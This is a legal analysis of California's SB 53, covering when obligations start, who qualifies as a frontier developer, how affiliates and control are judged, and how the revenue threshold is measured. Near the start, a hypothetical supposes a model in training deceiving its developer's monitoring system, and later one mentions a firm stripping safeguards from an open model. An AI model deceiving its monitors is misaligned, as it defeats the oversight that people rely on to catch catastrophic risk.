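The transparency report is due only when the model is released, not while the developer and outside testers are still working on it. The case for applying a rule from day 1 is strongest for whistleblower protection, because it covers warnings about foundation models of any size, including one still far below 10^26 operations.

Other duties concern the developer's "frontier models", and their start date is less certain. A model may count as a frontier model throughout a run that is meant to pass the threshold, or the company may be a frontier developer from day 1 but have no frontier model until day 58. The intent clause appears only in the definition of the developer, which favours the second reading, but the references to developing a frontier model favour the first.

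Suppose that on day 40, after 6.9 × 10^25 operations, the model deceives the company's monitoring system during ordinary use by the company's engineers, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the unfinished model is a frontier model, the company has 15 days to report this to the Office of Emergency Services. If it isn't, SB 53 only encourages a report. The company would clearly have to report the same behaviour on day 60. Constantin reported that OpenAI proposed covering models still in training, which could remove this uncertainty.

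The safety framework raises a similar question. SB 53 gives a large frontier developer no grace period to write one for its first frontier model. The cautious course is to publish the framework before training starts, because it must address the security of unreleased weights, which could be stolen on day 57 as easily as on day 59. The company could argue that it needs no framework until day 58, when it has a model for the framework to cover. Under either reading, if training passes the threshold before the release, the company must already have the framework in place when it releases the model, along with arrangements for sending summaries of its risk assessments on internal use to the state.

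### Cloud providers, contractors and their clients

Few companies own all the computers they train on. When a developer rents a cluster from a cloud provider, the developer trains the model, because it chooses the data, writes the code and starts the run. The more natural reading is that the developer also uses the computing power that the provider supplies, though someone could argue that the provider uses it because its machines perform the operations.

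SB 1047 supports this distinction, though only indirectly, since it never became law. It defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training" and set separate duties for anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the computers involved. These rules would have been largely unnecessary if hosting a run made the operator a developer. SB 53 has no equivalent rules, so a cloud provider that only hosts other companies' runs has no duties under it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still be frontier developers because they also build their own models.

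Unlike a company that only hosts training, a contractor that trains a model for a client has its own engineers run the training and direct the computers, so it has trained the model and used the computing power. The client is harder to classify. In everyday English, a company that orders and pays for a training run has initiated it. SB 53 uses "initiated", which can include someone who causes training to begin, instead of SB 1047's "performs", which would have pointed to the contractor.

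However, "initiated" may be meant only to cover unfinished runs, since it appears next to "has trained" and the committee staff and Steptoe both describe it as a matter of timing. On that reading, a client that left every technical decision to the contractor and accepted a finished model could argue that it neither trained the model nor started the run. That argument would be much weaker for a client that rented the cluster, set the size of the run and approved the data, because companies routinely act through contractors. Casper and colleagues recommend counting the computing power a developer obtains through purchases and partnerships, which would also treat the client as having used the computing power it paid for.

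The best reading is that the client and the contractor are both frontier developers when the client directs the run, but when the client buys a result, only the contractor is. If a bank with $5 billion in revenue hires an independent laboratory with $40 million, and only the laboratory counts, neither has to publish a safety framework or faces SB 53's penalties. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay in the newsletter Out of Control from before the Legislature's final vote, argues more generally that size thresholds favour large buyers who outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt firms.

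The contractor might owe a transparency report even if the public never sees the model, because giving the finished model to the client makes it available for use by a separate company. The contractor could argue that a client who commissioned the run isn't a "third party", and the text doesn't settle this.

### Partners in a joint run

Two unrelated companies could each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to training one model. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold, so the model is a frontier model. But neither company has exceeded that threshold itself, so if each company is a separate person, the model has no frontier developer.

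If the partners create a joint company to carry out the run, that company is a person and has used all the computing power. SB 1047 would also have covered less formal arrangements, because its definition of a person included joint ventures and groups acting in concert. Casper and colleagues also treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't split a project to stay below a threshold.

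Under SB 53, a court could reach the same result by treating the partnership as a person, or by holding that each partner used all of the computing power because both directed the whole run. The instruction to interpret the act liberally would support either reading. The partners would answer that the Legislature had a definition covering groups in SB 1047 and didn't reuse it, and that a company should not face penalties for operations somebody else performed. The argument for covering them is probably better where they share control of the run, but this is among the least certain cases under the definition. An uneven split is easier to decide, because a partner that contributes 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whatever the other one does.

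Companies under common control raise a further question, because SB 53 adds affiliates together for revenue and says nothing about adding their computing power.

### Buying a model or a company

A company that buys finished weights isn't a frontier developer, even if it then offers the model to millions of people, because it has not trained the model, initiated its training or used the computing power to train it. The seller is still a frontier developer. Selling the weights makes the model available for use and modification, so the seller must publish a transparency report by the time of the sale if it hasn't already done so. After the sale, the buyer will usually know the most about how the model behaves, but it has no duty to report incidents.

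If an investor buys all the shares of the company that trained the model, that company is still a frontier developer because it is still the same legal person. The investor doesn't become a frontier developer just by owning it, although the investor's revenue may move the company into the upper tier. If the two companies merge, the surviving company would normally take over the other's obligations.

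Read literally, the definition can leave out both developers of a model that is sold partway through training. Suppose a startup runs out of money after 7 × 10^25 operations and sells the unfinished model, but not the company, to a buyer that adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold, but the literal reading covers neither company, because the startup no longer intends to train it and the buyer has used only its own 5 × 10^25 operations. A court could attribute the startup's operations to the buyer on the theory that the buyer paid for them, but SB 53 refers to computing power that the person "has used", which is an awkward description of work another company finished before the sale.

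### Small changes to someone else's model

Many firms begin with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A firm might take one that its original developer trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22. The 50,000-chip cluster would finish the fine-tuning in a little over eight minutes.

The modified model probably qualifies as a frontier model, since SB 53 counts compute from the original training and from later changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative compute. But on the best reading, the firm isn't a frontier developer, because it has itself used 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. *More on SB 53* bases this conclusion on the words "the person has used", and adds that a company with over $500 million in revenue can therefore avoid SB 53's upper tier by licensing a model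 and customising it.

A reader of that essay asked in a comment why a firm that fine-tunes a model shouldn't count the original run too, since SB 53 includes that run in the model's total. The text gives this objection some support, because subdivision (h) measures the person's computing power against the "technical specifications" in subdivision (i), which include the rule about adding later changes to the original run. Acheson and Epstein's advice also leans this way. They tell companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute, and they don't say that companies can leave out another developer's operations.

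The counting rule, however, measures the total computing power that went into a model, while subdivision (h) concerns how much of it this person used. If the model's total were enough, the drafters would not have needed to mention the person's own use. The objector's reading would also make every student who fine-tuned a large open model on a rented chip a frontier developer, who would owe a transparency report on release. That would be hard to reconcile with the Legislature's aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, or with the review provision, under which the definition should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. Acheson and Epstein's list is a sensible precaution, but a company should count its own computing operations separately from those it inherited.

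Casper and colleagues would exclude the computing power used to train other developers' open models, partly because reliable figures are often impossible to find and partly because everyone already has access to those models. They would make an exception for a model that the same developer had recently released, so that it couldn't publish a half-trained model and then resume training with the count reset to zero. SB 53 needs no such exception because the developer's own earlier operations still count.

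If the firm instead made a heavier modification, adding 5 × 10^25 operations to the same open model at a cost of more than $10 million, SB 1047 would have made it the developer of a new covered model. Under SB 53, which has no lower threshold for fine-tuning, the firm would become a frontier developer only if it used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations of its own. Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can substantially change what a highly capable model does, and they give this as a reason a second threshold may appeal to regulators.

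### Who answers for a modified model

If the firm that modifies a model isn't a frontier developer, the original developer may worry that the law will hold it responsible for the changes. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet raised this concern in a September 2025 letter, which the California Legislature's analysis reproduces. They objected that SB 53 "does not account for the complexity of the AI value chain" and asked for a statement that a developer's obligations don't extend to models substantially modified by unaffiliated parties. Without it, they wrote, "accountability will be muddled and innovation chilled". The enacted law contains no such statement.

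*More on SB 53* notes that the rule requiring a transparency report for a substantially modified version doesn't specify who made the modification. The original developer of an open-weight model may not know that someone has changed it, or may be unable to identify who did. The essay proposes adding a sentence to clarify that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duty for the original developer.

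The existing text already comes close to saying this for transparency reports. The duty arises when a frontier developer is "deploying" the modified version. If a stranger fine-tunes an open model and puts it online, the stranger is deploying it, not the original developer. Latham & Watkins also conclude that SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers, unlike SB 1047, which would have required them to take steps against downstream misuse.

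The complaint is stronger for incident reports. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a model remains "its" after someone else has changed it. SB 1047 had a category of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some modified ones, and it required developers to report incidents involving derivatives only if they controlled those derivatives. SB 53 has neither the category nor the limit. Its 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can't miss the deadline for an incident it never learns about.

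In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) attributes problems of this kind to the assumption in many AI proposals that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. SB 53 avoids the worst consequence for open-source developers because it doesn't make them guarantee other people's versions of their models. But suppose a firm uses 10^22 operations to strip the safeguards from an open frontier model, and the altered model then helps someone kill 60 people in an attack. SB 53 doesn't require the firm to report the attack. It requires the original developer to report it only if the developer finds out and the altered model still counts as its own.

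## Which companies are counted together as affiliates

SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. A laboratory that trains a frontier model and has $40 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if a company with $4 billion in revenue controls it, but a smaller frontier developer if it is independent.

Section 22757.11(a), in the enacted text in AGORA, defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", either "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This covers a developer's parents, its subsidiaries, and its sister companies, which have the same controlling owner. They needn't have anything to do with AI. In this example, none of the companies sells to another:

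```
Holding company: no revenue of its own
├── Supermarket chain: $600 million
└── Laboratory: $40 million, trained a frontier model
    └── Data-labelling firm: $5 million

Laboratory and its affiliates: $645 million
```

The supermarkets' revenue puts the laboratory in the upper tier. If the holding company had only a small stake in the laboratory, that revenue wouldn't count and the total would be $45 million. The result depends on whether the holding company controls the laboratory, and SB 53 doesn't define "control".

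### Where a court could find a meaning of "control"

SB 53's definition of an affiliate is standard in American company law. Nearly the same wording appears in Rule 405, a federal securities regulation quoted in the guide *Control Person*, and in section 150 of California's Corporations Code (Justia's *CA Corp Code § 150* (2023)).

Rule 405 and the Corporations Code also define control. Under Rule 405, it means the power to "direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of another person, whether through votes, a contract or other means. Section 160(a) of the Corporations Code uses the same phrase for corporations, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*. Section 160(b) requires more than 50 per cent of the voting power, but only for the purposes of three listed sections of that code.

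The closest match to SB 53's wording is in a California banking law, section 1470 of the Financial Code, which differs by little more than commas (Public.Law's *Financial Code section 1470*). Unlike SB 53, section 1470 adopts a numerical definition of control by cross-reference to section 1250 of the same code. Under section 1250, anyone who can vote 25 per cent of a class of voting securities has control, and a holder of 10 per cent is presumed to have it (FindLaw's *California Code, Financial Code*).

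Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, one company controls another if it owns more than half of a class of the other's voting shares, controls the election of most of its directors, or has the power to exercise "a controlling influence" over its management. The law is often described as using only the first of these tests. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) quotes the full definition. The law also refers only to a company that controls or is controlled by another, and a legal article on JD Supra describes the resulting confusion over sister companies. SB 53 avoids that confusion by including companies under common control.

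The table applies these definitions to an investor that holds 30 per cent of a laboratory's votes, has no contract giving it further powers, and is the only shareholder with a large stake.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the 30 per cent investor have control? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Rule 405 | Power to direct management and policies | Depends on the facts |
| Corporations Code 160(a) | The same power | Depends on the facts |
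| Corporations Code 160(b) | More than 50 per cent of the votes | No |
| Financial Code 1250 | 25 per cent of a class of voting securities, or power to direct management and policies | Yes |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | More than 50 per cent of a class of voting shares, control over electing most directors, or controlling influence over management | Not through shares alone |
| Delaware's 2025 corporate law | For a minority holder, at least a third of the votes and influence comparable to a majority owner's | No |

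Whether an investor has control under Rule 405 depends partly on how many other shareholders vote. In an ordinary election, an investor with 30 per cent can choose the whole board if turnout is below 60 per cent. If everyone votes and the other shareholders unite, the investor can't choose anyone. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. Under the formula in *40% Is Less Than A Majority But Can It Be "Control"?* (2014), if 100 shares are voted for a five-member board, a holder needs about 18 to be sure of one seat and 35 to be sure of two, so 30 shares secure only one.

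The same article discusses *Busse v. United PanAm Financial*, in which a California appeals court ruled that alleging a holding of about 40 per cent was enough to plead common control. The court was deciding whether the case could continue and did not decide whether control existed. Delaware courts have reached different results for smaller holdings. In 1985, a judge found after a trial that a 31 per cent stockholder controlled a company. In 2013, another judge rejected a claim that a private equity firm controlled the restaurant company Morton's, although the firm held 27.7 per cent and two of its executives sat on Morton's ten-member board.

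Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, argues that American law has treated minority control as a question of fact since at least 1912, and that requiring a minimum of one third is a recent departure. Other scholars think the fact-based approach is the newer one, and Laster decided some of the disputed cases. The disagreement matters less under SB 53 because California's general definition of control, in section 160(a), has no minimum.

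Control in SB 53 therefore most likely means the power to direct a company's management and policies. Federal securities law and California corporate law both use this definition with the same affiliate formula, and a court that applied a percentage test would have to add a number that the Legislature left out. Congress also deliberately left control undefined in the Securities Act of 1933, so that it wouldn't depend on "a mathematical formula of 51 percent". On this reading, the 30 per cent investor probably doesn't control the laboratory through its votes alone, but it might if it could also appoint the chief executive or veto the budget.

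This test makes borderline cases hard to predict. Under a federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 230.410*, a company registering securities may disclaim control if there is reasonable doubt that control exists and the company states the relevant facts. SB 53 has no equivalent. A laboratory in a borderline case must decide for itself whether its largest investor's revenue counts, and it risks a penalty for having no safety framework if it decides wrongly.

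### Parents, founders and large investors

Affiliation seldom changes the tier of today's best-known AI companies, because most of them have more than $500 million in revenue on their own. It matters more for a laboratory that has little revenue but whose owner has a lot.

Google DeepMind is an easy case because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it. The whole Alphabet group's revenue counts even if the legal entity that trains a model sells nothing to the public. The same revenue counts if Google itself trains the model, because Google is then the developer and the rest of the group are its affiliates.

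xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. If xAI remains a separate company inside the group, SpaceX is its affiliate. If the two became a single legal person, SpaceX's revenue is the developer's own. The deal probably made no difference to xAI's tier, because Elon Musk controlled both companies beforehand, and SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellite internet would already have counted.

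A new laboratory that Musk controlled would likewise be a large frontier developer from its first frontier model, even with no customers, as long as he still controlled SpaceX. It is less certain whether Tesla's revenue would also count, because Musk has a minority stake in Tesla. In 2024, a Delaware court held that Musk, with about 22 per cent of the shares, had controlled Tesla when it approved his 2018 pay award. Laster counts this among the decisions that looked at actual influence, and notes that a higher court later reversed the remedy. The finding concerned one pay award, so it doesn't establish that Musk controls Tesla for every purpose.

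DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer, which funded it. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies. If Liang also controls both, they are affiliates because they are under common control, even if neither owns a share of the other. Funding alone wouldn't make them affiliates. If they are affiliates and DeepSeek trained a frontier model, High-Flyer's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's total, though the amount would depend on which of an investment firm's receipts are revenue.

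Microsoft is a harder case, though it probably isn't an affiliate of OpenAI. It received about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company in an October 2025 reorganisation, and later investment may have reduced that share. But the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which makes the Foundation an affiliate. Under the banking law's 25 per cent rule, a 27 per cent stake would be enough to make Microsoft an affiliate if the shares carried votes.

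OpenAI also depends on Microsoft for computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial commentary by Cape Fear Advisors, estimates that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in one set of accounts went to Microsoft. That gives Microsoft bargaining power. Rule 405 recognises control "by contract", but an ordinary supply contract doesn't let the supplier decide who runs the customer or what it builds. California's banking law explicitly excludes commercial contracts for goods and non-management services from its definition of control. A contract that let a supplier approve the customer's research plans or choose its executives could give the supplier control.

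### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's shares show how one company can have more than one plausible controller. Its stock market flotation closed on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes the classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
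| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

There is a strong case that the trust is a controlling person, because a board directs a corporation's business and the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. Before the company went public, the trust had four of the seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

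The co-founders also have a strong claim to control Anthropic. Their company holds most of the votes on general matters, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are Anthropic's chief executive and president. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Under SB 53, a court could find that both the trust and the founders control the company, because more than one person can have the power to direct a company's policies. The privacy law's majority-share test would also count both, because it applies to "any class" of voting security and each holds an entire class. Federal rules on foreign investment, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, go further than SB 53 by listing board representation and "a special share" among the means of control.

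None of this affects Anthropic's own tier, since Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. But if the founders' company controlled a second developer, that developer and Anthropic would be affiliates, and Anthropic's revenue would put the second developer in the upper tier. A laboratory controlled by a single co-founder probably wouldn't be an affiliate, because one founder can't direct the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust would then be the most likely controller.

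Amazon and Google have much larger financial stakes than the trust but much less formal power. After the flotation, Amazon was to own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent, generally without votes (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). Amazon also has convertible notes, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), but its non-voting shares gain votes only when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google had agreed to cap its stake at 15 per cent.

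Amazon's and Google's stakes together come to about 28 per cent, close to the 30 per cent held by the investor in the earlier example. That investor could vote its shares, but Amazon and Google generally can't vote theirs. They are also competitors, so there is no reason to combine their stakes unless they agreed to act together. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that both companies rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models. These relationships don't by themselves let either company direct Anthropic's policies. On the public facts, neither looks like an affiliate.

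### When sister companies split the training of one model

SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with its affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly combine their computing power. Subdivision (j), which defines a large frontier developer, refers to a developer "together with its affiliates". Subdivision (h), which defines a frontier developer, refers only to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use.

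Suppose a parent company with $4 billion in revenue wholly owns companies A and B. A trains a foundation model from scratch with 7 × 10^25 operations, and B trains it further with 5 × 10^25. Training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, so the finished model is a frontier model, but A and B each used less than 10^26.

Under a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer. The group's revenue doesn't change this, because subdivision (j) applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. A group with $4 billion in revenue could then release a frontier model without having to publish even the seven basic items or report a critical safety incident.

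The strongest argument for this literal reading is that the Legislature combined affiliates when counting revenue but not when defining a frontier developer two subdivisions earlier. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. Corporate law also treats sister companies as separate persons by default. The instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally doesn't plainly allow a court to insert "together with its affiliates" where the Legislature left it out. A company facing a penalty could also argue that it should be able to tell from the text whether the law covers it.

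A court could still find that the parent is a frontier developer without adding those words. If the parent planned the whole run, assigned the stages and paid for the machines, it initiated the training and arguably used all the computing power through its subsidiaries. This argument is stronger than the one for unrelated partners who each control only part of a run, because the parent directs everything. The instruction to construe the act liberally is also more useful here, since the court would be interpreting "used" and "initiated", which are already in the definition.

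The purpose of the law also favours coverage. A $4 billion group that divides a training run between two subsidiaries isn't one of the smaller companies the Legislature wanted to spare. California courts can also disregard the separation between companies that have no real independence from each other, if respecting it would produce an unjust result. Courts usually apply that doctrine to decide who must pay for a wrong, so using it to add up training operations would be unusual.

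The outcome probably depends on who directed the work:

| What happened | Who is probably the frontier developer |
|---|---|
| The parent planned both stages and directed A and B | The parent |
| A's engineers ran both stages, and B existed only on paper | A |
| A planned to stop at 7 × 10^25, and B's managers later decided on their own to continue | No one |
| A merged into B before the second stage | B, if a court treats A's earlier operations as its own |

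The third result follows from the law's text, though it is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. It may also happen when no one is trying to avoid the law, for instance when one division of a large group builds a general model and another adapts it years later.

### What an affiliate itself must do

A company has no duties under SB 53 just because it is an affiliate. The supermarket chain and the holding company in the first example don't have to publish a safety framework or report incidents. Their revenue only changes what the laboratory must do. If the laboratory breaks the law, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from it, and the parent isn't automatically liable. A parent that directs the training may be a frontier developer itself.

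This leaves some gaps inside corporate groups. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to the frontier developer. It would cover a misleading public statement by the holding company's chief executive about the laboratory's model only if the executive was speaking for the laboratory or the holding company was also a frontier developer. The laboratory must share anonymous safety reports with its own officers and directors, but it need not share them with the holding company's.

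Whistleblowers could have a more serious problem if they work for a parent company that isn't itself a frontier developer. SB 53 defines a covered employee by the person's responsibilities and doesn't specify the employer, but it prohibits only frontier developers from retaliating. If the parent employs the safety team that assesses the laboratory's models and fires a member for warning the Attorney General, that person may have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

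SB 53 doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a "third party", so it is unclear whether a laboratory must publish a transparency report before giving a model to one. If a laboratory gives a model to a sister company for its daily work, the laboratory could call this internal use, since SB 53 treats the companies as a group when it measures revenue. The opposing argument is that the sister company is a separate legal person and the law combines affiliates only to measure revenue. The second reading follows the text more closely, and it would require a report before the sister company began using the model.

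### Subsidiaries, spin-offs and investors without votes

The affiliate rule blocks the easiest way to avoid the upper tier. The July 2025 version of the bill counted only a developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have stayed below it by training its models in a subsidiary that sold nothing. The enacted law also counts the revenue of the subsidiary's parent and sister companies, including any sister company that sells the models.

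A spin-off ends affiliation only if it also ends control. Suppose the $4 billion parent gives all its shares in the laboratory to its own shareholders. If one founder holds most of the parent's votes, that founder now holds most of the laboratory's votes too, and the companies are still affiliates. If thousands of investors own the parent and none dominates, common control probably ends, provided the parent doesn't keep control through a contract or by choosing the laboratory's managers. The laboratory would then move to the lower tier once the parent's revenue no longer counted.

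A company could also use non-voting shares to provide most of a laboratory's money and receive most of its profits while an independent board ran it. The laboratory could have $10 billion to spend on training and still be a smaller frontier developer if its own revenue was $40 million. A court would look for other sources of power, such as vetoes over the budget or a right to replace the chief executive, but a large investment alone wouldn't make the two companies affiliates. Investors have put billions of dollars into non-voting shares in Anthropic, though this doesn't suggest an attempt to avoid SB 53, since Anthropic is in the upper tier anyway.

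Few large companies are likely to give up a valuable laboratory to avoid publishing a safety framework and risking a penalty of $1 million per violation. A parent that split a training run between two subsidiaries would give up much less, because it would keep both of them and the model. If the literal reading prevailed, the split would also free the group from the basic duties that apply to every frontier developer.

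## How the $500 million is measured

Under the enacted text in AGORA, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million "in the preceding calendar year". SB 53 doesn't define revenue, name an accounting standard, or give any agency the power to settle the meaning by regulation. Law firms have mostly repeated the test. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, advise developers to check whether they meet it but don't suggest how to measure revenue. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) shortens the test to "prior-year revenue".

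How revenue is measured matters to a company close to the $500 million threshold, or to one growing so fast that last year's revenue is a small fraction of this year's, but not to one that takes in billions every month.

### What counts as revenue

Revenue is what a business earns, mainly by selling goods and services. Money from investors or lenders isn't revenue. The French AI company Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026), and none of that would count towards the $500 million.

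A grant to a company isn't a sale either, so it should normally stay out of the total. The treatment of donations to nonprofits is less clear, because they record donations as revenue under American accounting rules. A nonprofit that trained a frontier model with $600 million in donations could argue that "gross revenues" means business income, but its accounts would show revenue above the threshold.

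Interest income raises a similar problem. A laboratory with $15 billion in the bank at 4 per cent earns $600 million a year in interest. Company accounts usually list interest separately from revenue, so the laboratory would probably stay in the lower tier, but a broader definition of revenue could put it in the upper one.

"Gross" means before subtracting costs, so losses don't help a company avoid the upper tier. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to a draft share prospectus described by Reuters and cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Most of the loss was an accounting charge, but SB 53's revenue test uses only the $4.6 billion.

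"Annual" most naturally means the total for the year, not a yearly rate. A company that made its first sale on 1 October and took in $150 million by 31 December was earning at a rate of $600 million a year, but its revenue for that year was $150 million. "In excess of" means that exactly $500 million isn't enough.

The definition doesn't limit revenue to sales in California or sales of AI. *More on SB 53* points out that the test uses the whole company's revenue, so a supermarket chain's revenue can put its sister laboratory in the upper tier. A foreign developer must convert its revenue into dollars, but SB 53 doesn't specify an exchange rate. Revenue of €440 million is $484 million at $1.10 to the euro and about $515 million at $1.17, so a company could be above or below the threshold depending on whether it used the average rate for the year or the rate on the last day.

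### How other California rules measure it

California's privacy law has the most similar wording. According to the bill text on LegiPlex, it covers a business that, as of 1 January, "had annual gross revenues in excess of" $25 million in the preceding calendar year, and it allows that figure to be adjusted. When the state wrote regulations under that law, businesses asked whether only Californian revenue counted. The California Attorney General replied in *FSOR Appendix A*, a set of responses to public comments, that the law had no such limit and that adding one would be inconsistent with it. The Attorney General also enforces SB 53 and would have little reason to read the same words more narrowly there.

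Like SB 53, the climate law SB 261 has a $500 million revenue threshold. It requires companies above the threshold to disclose their financial risks from climate change, though a federal appeals court has paused its enforcement. SB 261 doesn't define "revenue", so the state's air regulator did. California Air Resources Board's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), the July 2026 text of the rule, adopts the tax code's definition of "gross receipts". Goodwin's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that this includes interest and dividends, so companies must adjust the revenue in their ordinary accounts before applying the test. Under that definition, the laboratory with $15 billion in the bank might be above the threshold, though the tax code's exception for some income from investing cash reserves might keep it below.

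| | SB 53 | Privacy law | Climate disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of revenue | None | None | Gross receipts under the tax code |
| Period | Preceding calendar year | Preceding calendar year | The lower of the two previous fiscal years |
| Revenue from outside California | Counts, on the natural reading | Counts | Counts |
| Corporate groups | Adds all affiliates | Attorney General left the question open | Tests each company separately |
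| Adjustment for inflation | No | Yes | No |

A third rule points towards ordinary company accounts. Title 5, section 74002 of the California Code of Regulations governs how private colleges calculate a yearly fee. It defines "annual gross revenue" as what a college earned from teaching and related services in its last fiscal year, and requires colleges to follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard American rules for company accounts. The definition leaves out tuition received but not yet earned.

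The same approach would work well for AI subscriptions. If a customer pays $360 million on 1 December for three years of access, the developer has earned $10 million of it by 31 December. Counting the whole payment as revenue for that year would greatly overstate the size of the developer's business.

A court would probably start with GAAP revenue for an American company, because that is what "revenue" ordinarily means in business and auditors often check the figure. The climate rule uses gross receipts instead, but a regulator chose that definition for a different statute, partly because companies already report the figure on their tax forms.

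### Sales through a cloud partner

Similar businesses can report different revenue under GAAP. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If a customer pays $100 for Claude through one of these marketplaces, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and lists the marketplace's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners, which Semafor reports is 20 cents of each dollar.

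The company that controls a service and is responsible for delivering it to the customer is the principal, and it records the full price as revenue. An agent records only its fee or share. Anthropic considers itself the principal in its cloud sales, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure. Both methods comply with GAAP, according to The Decoder. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which company is the principal.

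Suppose a laboratory sells $200 million of AI services directly and customers pay another $400 million for its models through a cloud partner. If the laboratory is the principal in the cloud sales, its revenue is $600 million and it is in the upper tier. If it is an agent that keeps 20 per cent of those sales, its revenue is $280 million.

If the contracts make the cloud partner the seller, it seems that a developer acting as an agent can use the lower figure despite the word "gross". The other $320 million would be the partner's revenue, so the developer would have nothing to subtract. A developer that had recorded the full price in its accounts would have a much weaker case for using the lower figure only for SB 53.

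The choice has a smaller effect for a company with Anthropic's mix of sales. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only its own share would reduce its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the choice would change such a company's tier only if its gross revenue was above $500 million and no more than about $555 million.

### Payments between affiliates

Suppose a laboratory sells access to its model only to a sister company, for $300 million a year. The sister company takes in $350 million a year selling the finished product to the public. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $650 million, although only $350 million came from outside the group.

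SB 53 refers to what a developer and its affiliates "collectively had", which favours the lower figure, because payments between members add nothing to what the group has. Consolidated accounts, which present a parent and its subsidiaries as one business, also leave out internal payments. Nelson Mullins advises developers to determine their "consolidated gross revenue (including affiliates)". The California Air Resources Board tests each company separately, but it also excludes sales between members of the same tax reporting group.

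A company could still dispute how revenue is measured when the developer and its affiliates have no shared accounts. If one person controls two companies directly, as Liang Wenfeng may control DeepSeek and High-Flyer, there may be no parent company that produces consolidated accounts for both. Somebody would then have to add the two companies' revenues and subtract the payments between them.

### A yearly total and an annualised rate

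AI companies often announce annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. The Decoder describes the usual method as multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13. A fast-growing company's annualised figure in December can be far higher than its actual revenue for that year.

If a company's annualised revenue rises evenly from zero in January to $1 billion in December, its average rate is $500 million, so it earns about $500 million that year. It is then on the threshold, and one more large order could move it into the upper tier. Other companies could reach the same December rate with very different totals:

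| Annualised revenue during the year | Revenue for the year | Tier in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion throughout | $1 billion | Upper |
| Rises evenly from zero to $1 billion | About $500 million | Too close to tell |
| Grows by the same percentage each month, from $87 million to $1 billion | About $374 million | Lower |

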